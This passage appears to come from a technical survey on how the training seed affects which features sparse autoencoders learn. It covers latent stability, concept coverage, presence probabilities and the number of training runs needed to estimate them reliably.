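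Nobody has tested why the two results differ. The SAE in *Position* reads the residual stream and has half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose's, which read an MLP's output. A dip is consistent with the synthetic experiments, because a common cluster can also receive more latents than it has features, and spare latents reduce agreement between runs. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the field's view is that frequent, semantically clear latents are stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary. That holds at the extremes of frequency, but not in Paulo and Belrose's middle range.

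### What they respond to

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how varied a latent's tokens are by the entropy

$$H_i = -\sum_v \pi_i(v)\log \pi_i(v),$$

where $\pi_i(v)$ is the share of latent $i$'s firings that fall on token $v$. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally often on 20 tokens has an entropy of 3.0. Stable and unstable latents both split into a low-entropy and a high-entropy group, but the groups contain different things. Unstable latents range from punctuation and formatting to word fragments. Stable ones range from single words or close synonyms to concepts that many different words can express.

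Stable latents were also about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have an automatic explanation that correctly predicted their firing in all 14 held-out passages. Typical explanations of unstable latents were "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" and words ending in "-el". Stable latents responded, for example, to reflexive pronouns or to expressions of purpose such as "so as to".

The next table gives the percentage of explanations that contain certain words, by reappearance probability. It includes only latents whose explanations scored above 0.7.

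| Word in the explanation | Below 0.05 (1,020 latents) | 0.05 to 0.10 (220) | 0.90 to 0.95 (1,053) | 0.95 and above (6,547) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| starting | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| letter | 10.8% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| phrase | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| expression | 1.0% | 3.6% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| construction | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 6.0% |

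Much of the change occurs between the first two columns. Explanations of latents that reappear in 5% to 10% of runs contain "phrase" five times as often as explanations of latents that reappear in fewer than 5%. The focus on spelling is therefore mainly found in latents that almost never reappear.

GPT-5 could guess stability from the explanations alone. Gerasimov and colleagues gave it 100 explanations labelled 0 or 1, without telling it what the labels meant, and it classified 88 of 100 new ones correctly. That test set contained equal numbers of stable and unstable latents, whereas the dictionary has far more stable ones. By the percentages in the table, about 740 stable latents and about 400 unstable ones have "substring" in their explanations, so a latent that detects a substring is still more likely to be stable.

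### What happens when researchers remove them

To find out how much stable and unstable latents contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues randomly drew $N$ stable latents or $4N$ unstable ones for each number $N$, set their activations to zero and decoded what remained. They measured the explained variance of this reduced reconstruction. They also put it into GPT-2 in place of the original activations and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They repeated each draw ten times.

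Going by the average frequencies, the factor of four more than compensates for unstable latents firing less often. $N$ stable latents fire $0.0044N$ times per token, and $4N$ unstable ones fire $0.0072N$ times, or about 1.6 times as often. Even so, removing the unstable latents barely changed explained variance and raised the prediction loss only modestly. Removing far fewer stable latents worsened both measures much more.

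Latents that fire equally often can differ in how strongly they fire. The reconstruction error depends on squared activations, so the larger activations of some stable latents count heavily. Unstable latents contribute little to the reconstruction, and part of the gap between them and stable latents arises because they fire more weakly.

Weak latents also differ more between dictionaries when the measure ignores decoder directions. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) weight each latent by its average squared activation, or energy. They then distribute the energy of one dictionary over the latents of another so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Each unit of energy moved between two latents adds more mismatch the less their activations coincide. In three small language models, with two dictionary widths each, the weakest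 latents, which together held 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the total mismatch. The strongest latents, which together held 50%, accounted for only 16% to 29%.

In vision models the pattern is less consistent. For each SAE, Li selected the latents whose ablation had nearly the same effect as ablating their matches in all four other runs, and compared them with 200 random sets of equal size from the same SAE. In all five SAEs for layer 6 of DINOv2, and four of the five for SigLIP, the selected latents reconstructed more variance than every random set. This held in only one of the narrower SAEs for layer 11 of DINOv2. In two others, the selected latents reconstructed more variance than only 50 and 28 of the 200 sets.

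*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a result that seems opposite to the masking result. It ranks latents by how much removing each one alone raises the prediction loss. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Results were similar in four other models. Removing a single latent could raise GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 17%.

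Most of these latents belong to the combinations that reconstruct the massive activations, so the damage comes from breaking a cancellation and doesn't show that they represent important concepts. The effect is confined to the top of the ranking. Across all latents, importance and reproducibility were weakly positively correlated in every model, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.19. In the two Gemma 2 models, where the direction is less dominant, 87% and 92% of the top 50 reappeared. When the SAEs no longer had to reconstruct the direction, the ten most important latents reappeared 1.4 to 2.0 times as often as the average latent.

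The masking experiment probably avoided the problem because Gerasimov and colleagues normalised the activations before training. Their SAEs explain about 89% of the variance in GPT-2's activations. The SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* explain 99.6% in total but only about 86% outside the dominant direction. The 89% is much closer to the second figure, which suggests that the dominant direction had little influence in the masking experiment.

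### Interpretable latents that only one run finds

Paulo and Belrose scored automatic explanations for every latent in two of their dictionaries. They tested each explanation on 200 passages, half of which activate the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the explanations scored above 0.8. A significant fraction of the latents found in only one run had explanations that scored highly.

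One such latent fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The cosine between this latent and its match in the second run is 0.10, below the chance level of about 0.16. The match has an unrelated explanation, about characters embedded in longer, often non-English words, which scored 0.56. Another latent fires on definite articles and similar words in formal legal language (explanation score 0.91, cosine with its match 0.27), and a third fires on abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations (0.85 and 0.44).

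Paulo and Belrose chose these examples by looking for a high score in the first run and a low one in the second. The examples show that clear but unmatched latents exist, but not how common they are. The second run may also have a closer latent than the match at 0.10, because Hungarian matching can pair the closest one with a different latent from the first run. Since all three examples concern legal text, the second run might cover that area with latents that divide it differently.

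A good explanation doesn't prove that the language model uses the pattern, since latents trained on a GPT-2 with random weights can also score highly. A score of 0.865 on a balanced test also doesn't guarantee a high F1 score on ordinary text, where nearly all tokens are negative examples and even a low false positive rate can greatly reduce precision. These latents still matter for coverage, because if the list of concepts included country names in Supreme Court citations, the first run might well have a detector that the second lacks.

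### Predicting stability from a single run

Finding out which latents are stable normally takes many training runs, but Lim and colleagues tried to predict it from one. They calculated six statistics for each latent in their SAEs for Pythia 70M and fitted a logistic regression to distinguish latents found in both other runs from those found in neither. They excluded latents found in only one of the other runs. They also excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, so that the classifier couldn't succeed just by spotting dead latents.

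The predictions were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. With $k = 64$, all six statistics together gave an AUROC of 0.869, while firing frequency alone gave 0.610.

| Statistic | What it measures | AUROC alone | AUROC of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
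| Neighbour crowding | average cosine with the ten nearest decoder directions in the same dictionary | 0.816 | 0.837 |
| Reconstruction contribution | rise in squared error when the latent is off, on tokens where it fires | 0.802 | 0.867 |
| Mean activation | average activation on tokens where it fires | 0.780 | 0.831 |
| Encoder norm | length of the encoder row | 0.614 | 0.860 |
| Firing frequency | share of tokens on which it fires | 0.610 | 0.869 |
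| Encoder bias | constant added to the latent's score | 0.545 | 0.865 |

Frequency adds no predictive power once the other five predictors are known. Crowding is the best single predictor, and latents with close neighbours tend to reappear. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction but could rotate the directions within a crowded region.

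A crowded latent could pass the 0.7 cut-off by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart, so Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents fire. The activations of a stable latent and its best match had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The correlation with the best match was highest, at 0.95, in the most crowded tenth of latents. They also rotated the other dictionary at random, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any real correspondence, and labelled the latents with the best remaining matches as stable. Crowding then predicted these labels no better than chance.

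Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that need latents in every run, while isolated latents may arise by chance from the initialisation. The explanation for isolated latents is plausible, because a latent that training has barely moved from its random starting direction would have few close neighbours and no counterpart in other runs.

The result can fit the account in which runs choose different directions within a shared region, even though Gerasimov and colleagues made latents unstable by crowding 20 directions into a plane. The unstable latents in GPT-2 span roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, and latents can be far apart in a region that large. They can therefore occupy fewer dimensions than stable latents and still be isolated by Lim and colleagues' measure.

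The classifier works across runs and can also work across models. When trained on Pythia 70M, it scored 0.846 on Pythia 160M, compared with 0.852 for a classifier trained on Pythia 160M's own labels. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's range. It then scored 0.772, compared with 0.823 for GPT-2's own classifier. It transferred poorly between stages of training, scoring 0.697 when fitted after 50 million tokens and applied after 1 billion.

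A researcher with one dictionary could use such a classifier to flag detectors that another run would probably lack, but not to find concepts that the dictionary is missing.

### Do unstable latents matter?

The parts of the dictionary that change with the seed are largely unimportant for reconstruction, as one would expect if unstable latents mostly detect word fragments and removing them hardly affects the model. The masking experiment and the energy comparison both support this. The main exception comes from the unusual effect of massive activations.

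It doesn't follow that every unstable latent is unimportant. Averaged over all tokens, the effect of removing a latent is

$$\text{average effect} = (\text{share of tokens where it fires}) \times (\text{average effect where it fires}).$$

Suppose one latent fires on 0.001% of tokens and another on 0.44%, and that removing them raises the loss on those tokens by 1 and 0.01 respectively. Averaged over all tokens, the effects are 0.00001 and 0.000044, so the second latent looks over four times as important, although the first has a hundred times the effect when it fires. The masking experiment also removes latents in random groups, so a few important ones could go unnoticed among many that do little.

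Some evidence suggests that unstable latents are weak even when they fire. Lim and colleagues measure a latent's contribution to reconstruction only on tokens where it is active, and this measure separates stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.802. Stable latents probably contribute more, since they have larger activations in GPT-2. But at that AUROC, an unstable latent would still contribute more than a stable one in about a fifth of random pairs. Some directions that few runs share are also useful for reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from latents that recur across runs and trained it further, some latents moved to directions with a lower reappearance probability.

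Reconstruction error is a poor measure of whether a concept is worth detecting. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between how often a latent fires and how well its explanation predicts its activations. One of the clearest latents, for a raised half of the diaphragm, had an F1 score of 0.97 but fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples. A rare latent can therefore represent a precise and medically meaningful concept, though the study doesn't report whether this one reappears under another seed.

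Ordinary training gives rare concepts little weight because it minimises the average error. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) compares it with training that focuses on the worst errors. Autoencoders trained the second way reconstructed rare tokens better and learned latents that specialise in rare concepts, but their average error was slightly higher. The paper proposes labelling these latents in advance and investigating further whenever one of them fires strongly.

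A monitor like this only works if the latent exists, and the latent's average contribution to reconstruction hardly matters. The same is true of coverage, which counts a concept that occurs once in a million tokens as much as one that occurs in every sentence. The evidence that most unstable latents detect spelling patterns is more relevant here than the masking result, because it suggests that many of them wouldn't be on a list of meaningful concepts anyway. But that evidence describes the typical unstable latent at one layer of GPT-2, and the Supreme Court latent shows that a run can also miss a concept that a researcher might reasonably have listed.

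## How does the seed decide whether a listed concept is found?

Because some unmatched latents are interpretable, Paulo and Belrose conclude that a single training run probably misses a number of interpretable features. This is plausible, but the overlap figures alone don't establish it, because they measure how many latents match rather than how many concepts each run covers. When a latent has no counterpart in a second run, another latent there may still detect the same concept.

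### Why 30% overlap doesn't mean 30% coverage

A 30% overlap between two runs doesn't determine whether they cover the same listed concepts. In the Llama dictionary with 131,000 latents, it means that about 39,000 latents have a counterpart in the second run. A list of 500 concepts needs at most 500 latents, or 0.4% of the dictionary. Both runs have the same coverage if the detectors for all 500 concepts are among the shared latents and their counterparts work equally well, but the second run could in principle miss the whole list if none of the detectors are shared.

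Real lists are probably closer to the first case, because people list concepts they have names for, and latents with clear meanings reappear more often than latents for word fragments. The presence rule also accepts any latent that scores well enough, whatever its direction. A latent whose decoder has a cosine of 0.6 with the original fails the usual matching test, but it may fire on nearly the same tokens. Such latents should be fairly common, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs lie in much the same region.

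A latent can also have a counterpart in another dictionary even though no latent there detects its concept well. Choi and colleagues describe a latent in a ReLU SAE for CLIP, a vision model, that responds broadly to beer-related objects. In a dictionary trained with their own method, ConSDL, five latents have a cosine above 0.7 with it, but they respond to narrower features such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. A decoder-only rule would count the original latent as shared, although perhaps none of the five detects the whole concept well. This example compares two training methods, but two seeds could differ in the same way.

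So a latent's reappearance probability is only a rough guide to whether the next run will find its concept. It isn't a guaranteed lower bound, because counterparts sometimes detect the concept less well than the original did.

### A presence probability for each concept

Each listed concept $c$ has a presence probability $p_c$, the chance that a newly trained dictionary contains it under the presence rule. Let $X_c$ be 1 if a run finds the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The run finds $N = \sum_c X_c$ concepts, and its coverage is $C = N/|G|$, where $|G|$ is the length of the list.

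The average of $X_c$ over many runs is $p_c$, so expected coverage is the mean presence probability:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{c} p_c.$$

This holds even if some concepts tend to appear or disappear together. The variance of the count does depend on such links:

$$\mathrm{Var}(N) = \sum_c p_c(1-p_c) + \sum_{c \neq d}\mathrm{Cov}(X_c, X_d).$$

If the concepts are independent, the second sum is zero. Dividing the variance of $N$ by $|G|^2$ gives the variance of coverage.

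Two runs disagree about a concept if the first finds it and the second doesn't, or the other way round. Each of these has probability $p_c(1-p_c)$ when the runs are independent, so the expected number of concepts on which they disagree is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sum_c 2\,p_c(1-p_c).$$

Here only the runs have to be independent of each other, and the concepts can be related in any way.

The term $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$ and zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, so concepts that every run finds, or that no run finds, add nothing to the variation.

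Like a reappearance probability, a presence probability belongs to a particular training recipe and a particular source of randomness.

### A list of 100 concepts

Suppose a list contains 60 concepts that a run finds with probability 0.95, 25 with probability 0.5 and 15 with probability 0.05. The numbers are invented, but the shape resembles the reappearance probabilities of latents, most of which are close to 0 or 1. Assuming independence, each group contributes the following:

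| Presence probability | Concepts | Expected number found | Variance of the number found | Expected disagreements between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 57.0 | 2.85 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| All | 100 | 70.25 | 9.81 | 19.6 |

A run finds 70 concepts on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{9.81} \approx 3.1$. The totals of two runs differ by only about 3.5 on average, but the runs disagree on about 20 concepts. Each finds roughly ten that the other misses, so their totals stay close. The 25 uncertain concepts account for almost two thirds of the disagreements.

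A researcher who wants to rule something out cares most about the concepts missing from a run. In this example, a run misses about 30 concepts, and a second run would find about ten of them. A third of the apparent absences would therefore be due to the seed, even if coverage hardly changes between runs. Positive findings are more reliable, since the second run would find about 86% of the concepts that the first one found.

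Mean coverage alone doesn't determine how often two runs disagree about which concepts are found. If every run finds the same 70 of 100 concepts, mean coverage is 70% and two runs never disagree. If all 100 concepts have a presence probability of 0.7, mean coverage is again 70%, but two runs disagree on 42 of them on average.

### When runs lose concepts together

The standard deviation of 3.1 is based on the assumption that each concept is found independently of the others, but real concepts are probably related. For instance, a run in which many latents die has fewer left for every rare concept on the list, and a run with few latents for chemistry may miss several chemical elements at once.

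Even weak links of this kind widen the spread considerably. If each pair among the 25 uncertain concepts has a correlation of 0.1, the covariances add $25 \times 24 \times 0.1 \times 0.25 = 15$ to the variance, and the standard deviation rises from 3.1 to 5.0. If all 25 always appear or disappear together, the standard deviation rises to 12.6, and a run finds either about 83 concepts or about 58. In both cases, two runs still disagree on an average of 19.6 concepts, but in the second case some pairs of runs disagree on about 7 and others on about 32.

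Concepts can also compete for limited room. In the earlier example of ten equally useful features with room for only eight, every run finds exactly eight, so coverage is the same for every seed. But each feature has a presence probability of 0.8, so two runs differ on an average of $10 \times 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 3.2$ features.

Comparing several runs can show which effect dominates. If concepts are found independently of each other, the variance in the number found is half the average number of concepts on which two runs disagree. A larger variance implies that runs tend to lose concepts together, and a smaller one implies that concepts tend to replace each other.

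One experiment suggests that losing one concept need not affect others. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* removed one of ten image classes, the tench (a fish), from the data used to train SAEs on embeddings from the vision model DINOv3. The error in detecting the other nine classes changed by between −0.009 and 0.012. However, the experiment changed the data rather than the seed, and ten broad classes are unlikely to compete for latents.

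### Scores near the cut-off

A run can miss a concept because none of its latents represent it, or because its best latent for the concept scores slightly below the cut-off. Both cases lower coverage by the same amount.

Small slips in the score can produce the whole pattern in the example. Suppose the best F1 for a concept varies between runs in a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $s$. The concept is present when the score reaches the cut-off $\tau$, so

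$$p_c = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_c - \tau}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s = 0.03$ and $\tau = 0.8$, concepts with mean scores of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 have presence probabilities of about 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05. Differences of 0.05 in average detector quality thus separate the concepts that runs almost always find from those they almost never find.

The cut-off therefore affects stability as well as coverage. In this model, lowering it to 0.75 raises expected coverage from 70 to 91 and halves the disagreements to about 10, even though the dictionaries are unchanged. If the disagreements came from latents that were missing altogether, a small change in the cut-off would make little difference. Publishing the best F1 for every concept in every run would show whether latents are missing or fall just below the cut-off.

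Rare concepts are especially prone to flip between found and not found if the test data contain few examples of them. Suppose a concept occurs on 20 tokens and a latent never fires on anything else. If the latent catches 14 of them, its F1 score is 0.82. If it misses one more, the score drops to 0.79, which is below the threshold, and the concept no longer counts as found.

The tench experiment shows that a concept without its own latent can still score close to a cut-off. When the training data included tench, one TopK latent detected it with an F1 score of 0.98. When it didn't, the best combination of latents learned from other classes still reached 0.80. Whether the concept counts as lost therefore depends heavily on the cut-off and on whether the rule allows combinations of latents.

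Scores can also fall well below a strict cut-off even when the network clearly represents the concept. The same paper tested whether latents detect the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B, where a linear classifier on the activations identifies the letter with 95.8% accuracy. In five SAEs, the latent most closely aligned with each letter had an average F1 score between 0.19 and 0.68, depending on the SAE's type, width and sparsity. In one SAE, the latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so it roughly detected a "b" near the start of a word.

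### What repeated runs have shown

There is very little direct evidence on how likely an SAE is to contain a given concept when the seed is chosen at random. Nobody appears to have trained many ordinary SAEs on one language model with different seeds and published how many of them contain each concept on a fixed list. The available studies use few seeds, use artificial data, or report only averages over concepts.

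The closest thing to a concept-by-concept test comes from particle physics. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied PolarBERT, a model trained on data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. They trained four BatchTopK SAEs on the same events with different seeds, each with 1,024 latents. The SAEs had nearly identical reconstruction quality (explained variance of $0.9937 \pm 0.0001$) and no dead latents.

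Their test for a concept is stricter than an F1 cut-off. A latent has to separate events with the concept from events without it on held-out data, and has to do so again after the two groups are matched on five other properties, such as total light and the number of recorded pulses. The matching prevents a latent that only tracks brightness, for example, from passing as a detector of something else.

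Two of the concepts that passed in the reference run were bright events with few auxiliary pulses and events dominated by auxiliary pulses. Auxiliary pulses are those that the detector did not fully digitise, and they are more likely to be noise. A latent for the first concept passed in three of the four runs, but a latent for the second passed only in the reference run. Of these two concepts, the reference run therefore found both, two runs found only the first and one run found neither, although all four reconstructed the activations almost equally well.

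The two concepts are on the list partly because the reference run found them, which gives that run an advantage. The other three runs give a fairer estimate. Two of them found the first concept, and none found the second. Any list that researchers compile from one dictionary's latents has this bias, so coverage of the list will tend to fall when they retrain the dictionary.

In most of these failures, the concept still seems to be at least partly represented. All four runs had a latent that responded in much the same way to bright events with few auxiliary pulses, and three of the four had one with a similar response to auxiliary pulses. Some of these latents failed at least one check. In one run, two latents shared a brightness-related role that a single latent had in the others. A single-latent rule can miss this kind of split.

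Retraining with a new seed would probably not recover other missing concepts. The four SAEs were trained on the final layer, and none of their latents passed the test for the depth of an event in the detector. An SAE for layer 2 had a nearly perfect latent for it, with an AUROC of 0.986. A presence probability near zero can therefore mean that researchers looked in the wrong layer.

The ten-seed experiment in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* has more runs but much simpler data. Its concepts are clusters of points in two dimensions, with eight clusters in one dataset and twelve in another. The seed can substantially affect the F1 score of the best single latent on these clusters, which shows that the effect exists but not how large it is in a language model.

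The same data illustrate why some concepts are hard to find under any seed. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can detect a concept perfectly only if such a boundary separates all examples of the concept from everything else. No such boundary exists for a cluster surrounded by others. With an average of nine active latents per input, the best single latent for that cluster reached an F1 score of 0.405, and seven latents together reached 0.887. A cluster at the edge can have a perfect detector, but at the same sparsity its best single latent scored 0.475, and three together scored 0.996. A different run might produce a perfect single detector for the edge cluster, but no seed could produce one for the surrounded cluster.

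These F1 scores come from the best of the ten seeds. The paper reports the best because its theory concerns what SAEs can represent, and it gives means and standard deviations separately. A best-of-ten figure overestimates what one run will find. In the list of 100 concepts, the best of ten runs would find about 75, compared with 70 for an average run.

Choi and colleagues provide the best evidence on language models, but they report only averages. They trained three seeds for each of seven methods. For each of 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, they measured how well the single most useful latent in each dictionary performed. TopK SAEs had an average AUROC of 0.72 on Pythia 160M and 0.75 on GPT-2 small, and the standard deviation across seeds rounded to 0.00 for every method. On six image datasets, scored with a different metric, the standard deviation was at most 0.02.

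The dictionaries themselves differed much more. Across all the settings Choi and colleagues tested on real models, matched latents from different runs of the six existing SAE types had an average decoder cosine of about 0.71 and an average activation correlation of about 0.57. ConSDL raised these figures to 0.84 and 0.78, but its single-latent scores on the language tasks were about the same as TopK's. So dictionaries can agree much more closely across seeds without detecting concepts any better, which supports treating overlap and coverage as separate quantities.

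Individual concepts can still vary between seeds when the average is stable. If scores on the 113 tasks vary independently between seeds, the average's standard deviation is $\sqrt{113} \approx 10.6$ times smaller than a typical task's. A standard deviation that rounds to 0.00 is below 0.005, so individual tasks could have a standard deviation of up to about 0.05. In the model of scores near a cut-off, 0.03 was enough for two runs to disagree on a fifth of the list.

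### Dictionary size and concept frequency

Most work on concept coverage compares dictionaries of different sizes without repeating the training at each size. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) use concept lists that are unusually good for studying coverage. The lists contain 312 attributes that people labelled in photographs of birds, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. The team trained four types of SAE with 128 to 4,096 latents on embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2, then picked the latent with the highest F1 score for each attribute. They report no results across seeds, and their standard deviations are over dictionary sizes.

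This makes some of their results hard to interpret. With DINOv2 and the bird attributes, the average score of one type of SAE peaked at 256 latents, dropped sharply at 512 and partly recovered at larger sizes. The change in size may have caused the drop, or it may have been an unlucky run. If the seed affected each of the 312 attributes independently, the effects would mostly average out, so a seed could cause a drop like this only by lowering the scores of many attributes at once.

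Klotz and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries score better even without training. The best of 4,096 random latents matches an attribute better than the best of 128 because there are more candidates. They therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. The presence rule has the same weakness, since it also takes the best score over all latents. When a concept has few labelled examples and the cut-off is low, a latent can pass by chance, and this is unlikely to happen again in the next run.

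A rare concept is also less likely to get a latent that really detects it. Very few examples show birds with purple underparts, and none of the four images that most strongly activated the matched latents showed such a bird. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training examples.

Templeton and colleagues studied the link between frequency and coverage in 2024, on a much larger scale. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt that mentioned a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a human rater judged whether the explanation was specific to the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

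A more detailed test used 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and estimated how often each name occurred in the training data. Common names almost always had a latent, rare ones usually didn't, and larger dictionaries included rarer names. A dictionary became more than 50% likely to include a concept at a frequency slightly below one divided by its number of live latents. The three dictionaries had about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million live latents, so the largest reached 50% at slightly below one occurrence per 12 million tokens. After frequency was rescaled by the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of inclusion nearly coincided for the three dictionaries. By this rule, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents.

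Templeton and colleagues trained one dictionary at each size, so each curve comes from a single training run. Their "50% likely" therefore means that one dictionary contains half of the concepts of a certain frequency, not that a new run would have a 50% chance of containing a particular concept. The agreement between the three curves suggests that the overall relation doesn't depend much on the seed, but it doesn't show whether the same concepts would be found again.

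If a share $f$ of the concepts at some frequency is present on average, two independent runs could differ on anything from none of those concepts to a share of $2f(1-f)$. At $f = 0.5$, the runs would differ on none if half of the concepts were always present and the other half never were, and on 50% if each concept had an even chance in every run. A second seed could matter most for concepts at frequencies where about half are found, but there is no second run to check this.

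The number of live latents could also cause many concepts to be found or missed together. If this number varies between seeds, so does the halfway point, and a run with more dead latents would miss more concepts near that point in every category. Coverage would then vary more between seeds than if each concept were found or missed independently.

The study's rule for deciding whether a concept was present had borderline cases. A latent whose explanation mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Richard Feynman did not count as a Feynman latent, but one whose explanation said "especially" Richard Feynman barely did. Because a language model wrote the explanations, a slightly different latent, or even a second explanation of the same latent, could change whether the concept counted as found.

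## How many training runs does a coverage estimate need?

A few training runs are enough to estimate average coverage to within a few concepts, but it takes dozens to show that runs almost never find a particular concept. Extra runs reduce only the error from the training seed, not the errors from the choice of concepts and the evaluation.

### List, seed and evaluation

Someone interested in all 768 chess concepts can test every one, so the choice of list adds no error. More often the list is a sample from a larger set, such as 100 of the thousands of medical terms a model represents. Another 100 terms would give a different coverage estimate for the same dictionary.

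In the earlier example, 60 of 100 concepts have a presence probability of 0.95, 25 have 0.5 and 15 have 0.05. Suppose a researcher drew these 100 at random from a much larger pool with the same mix. The variance of the number that one run finds then has two parts:

$$\underbrace{|G|\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}_{20.9} \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_c p_c(1-p_c)}_{\text{seed: } 9.8} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_c (p_c-\bar p)^2}_{\text{list: } 11.1},$$

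where $\bar p$ is the mean presence probability. The standard deviation is 4.6 concepts with one run and 3.6 with an average over five. No number of runs brings it below 3.3, because the list stays the same. A single run on a list of 200 concepts does slightly better than five runs on 100, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points.

A longer list of concepts averages out seed effects only if a run's chance of finding one concept doesn't depend on whether it finds the others. If runs tend to miss many concepts together, only more runs help. Neither a longer list nor more runs corrects a biased list, such as one compiled from a single dictionary's latents.

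Evaluation adds error because the labelled test data are a finite sample and some procedures involve random choices or a language model as judge. Using the same test data for every run makes the runs comparable, but they then share any error that comes from those particular examples, so averaging over runs doesn't remove it.

### Average coverage

For a fixed list, the average over $n$ independent runs has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. In the example, averaging five runs reduces the standard deviation of the estimate from 3.1 concepts to 1.4.

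In practice, researchers have to estimate $\sigma$ from the same few runs. The usual 95% interval accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate with a factor from the t-distribution, and this factor is very large when there are only two or three runs. The table assumes that the estimate equals the true value of 3.1.

| Runs | Standard deviation of the average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | ± 28 concepts |
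| 3 | 1.8 | ± 7.8 |
| 5 | 1.4 | ± 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.0 | ± 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.7 | ± 1.5 |

Most of the gain comes by the fifth run, so five is a sensible minimum for average coverage. If the 25 uncertain concepts have pairwise correlations of 0.1, $\sigma$ rises to 5.0 and five runs give an interval of ± 6.2.

### One concept

A concept with presence probability $p$ is absent from all of $n$ runs with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

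$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a concept is absent from five training runs, the chance that a new run finds it could still be as high as 45% (the 95% upper confidence bound). This bound is 95% after one run, which rules out almost nothing, and 26% after ten. It takes 59 runs without the concept to lower the bound to 5%. For large $n$, the bound after $n$ such runs is close to $3/n$.

The same calculation applies to concepts that every run finds. If five out of five runs find a concept, we can conclude only that its presence probability is at least 55%. Concluding that it is at least 95% requires 59 out of 59 runs to find it. Mixed results are even harder to interpret. If three of five runs find a concept, the 95% interval for its presence probability is 15% to 95%.

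In the neutrino study by Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues, none of the three further runs found the latent for events dominated by auxiliary pulses. This result is compatible with a probability of up to 63% that any given run finds the latent.

These bounds hold for one concept chosen in advance. If a researcher checks a whole list and then picks out the absent concepts, some will be absent only by chance. In the example, five runs miss about 12 concepts, of which an average of 0.8 have a presence probability of 0.5. To be 95% confident about all 100 concepts at once, a researcher can reduce the chance of error for each bound from 5% to 0.05%. A bound of 5% then requires 149 runs.

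Training 59 SAEs is feasible only at a modest scale. Chanin (2026) reports in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that training an SAE with 32,768 latents on 300 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B takes about three hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, 59 runs take about 177 GPU-hours. With 1.5 billion tokens each, they take about 700.

Keeping each run's score, and not just whether it reached the cut-off, can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a concept's best F1 in five runs averages 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the cut-off is 0.8. With only five samples, the true standard deviation could be up to 2.9 times as large. Even then, if the scores are normally distributed and the mean is right, a new run would reach the cut-off only about 4% of the time. Counting only the five failures gives an upper bound of 45%. The lower estimate depends on the scores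 being normally distributed. If most runs lack the latent and a few have an excellent one, five low scores provide no information about the good runs.

### How noisy are the benchmarks?

Chanin's May 2026 audit measures both evaluation noise and seed effects in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. None of the tests is a coverage count, but sparse probing comes close. It picks the latents that best indicate a labelled concept, trains a classifier on them and reports its accuracy. The original version uses 5 datasets, and a newer one called sae-probes uses 113.

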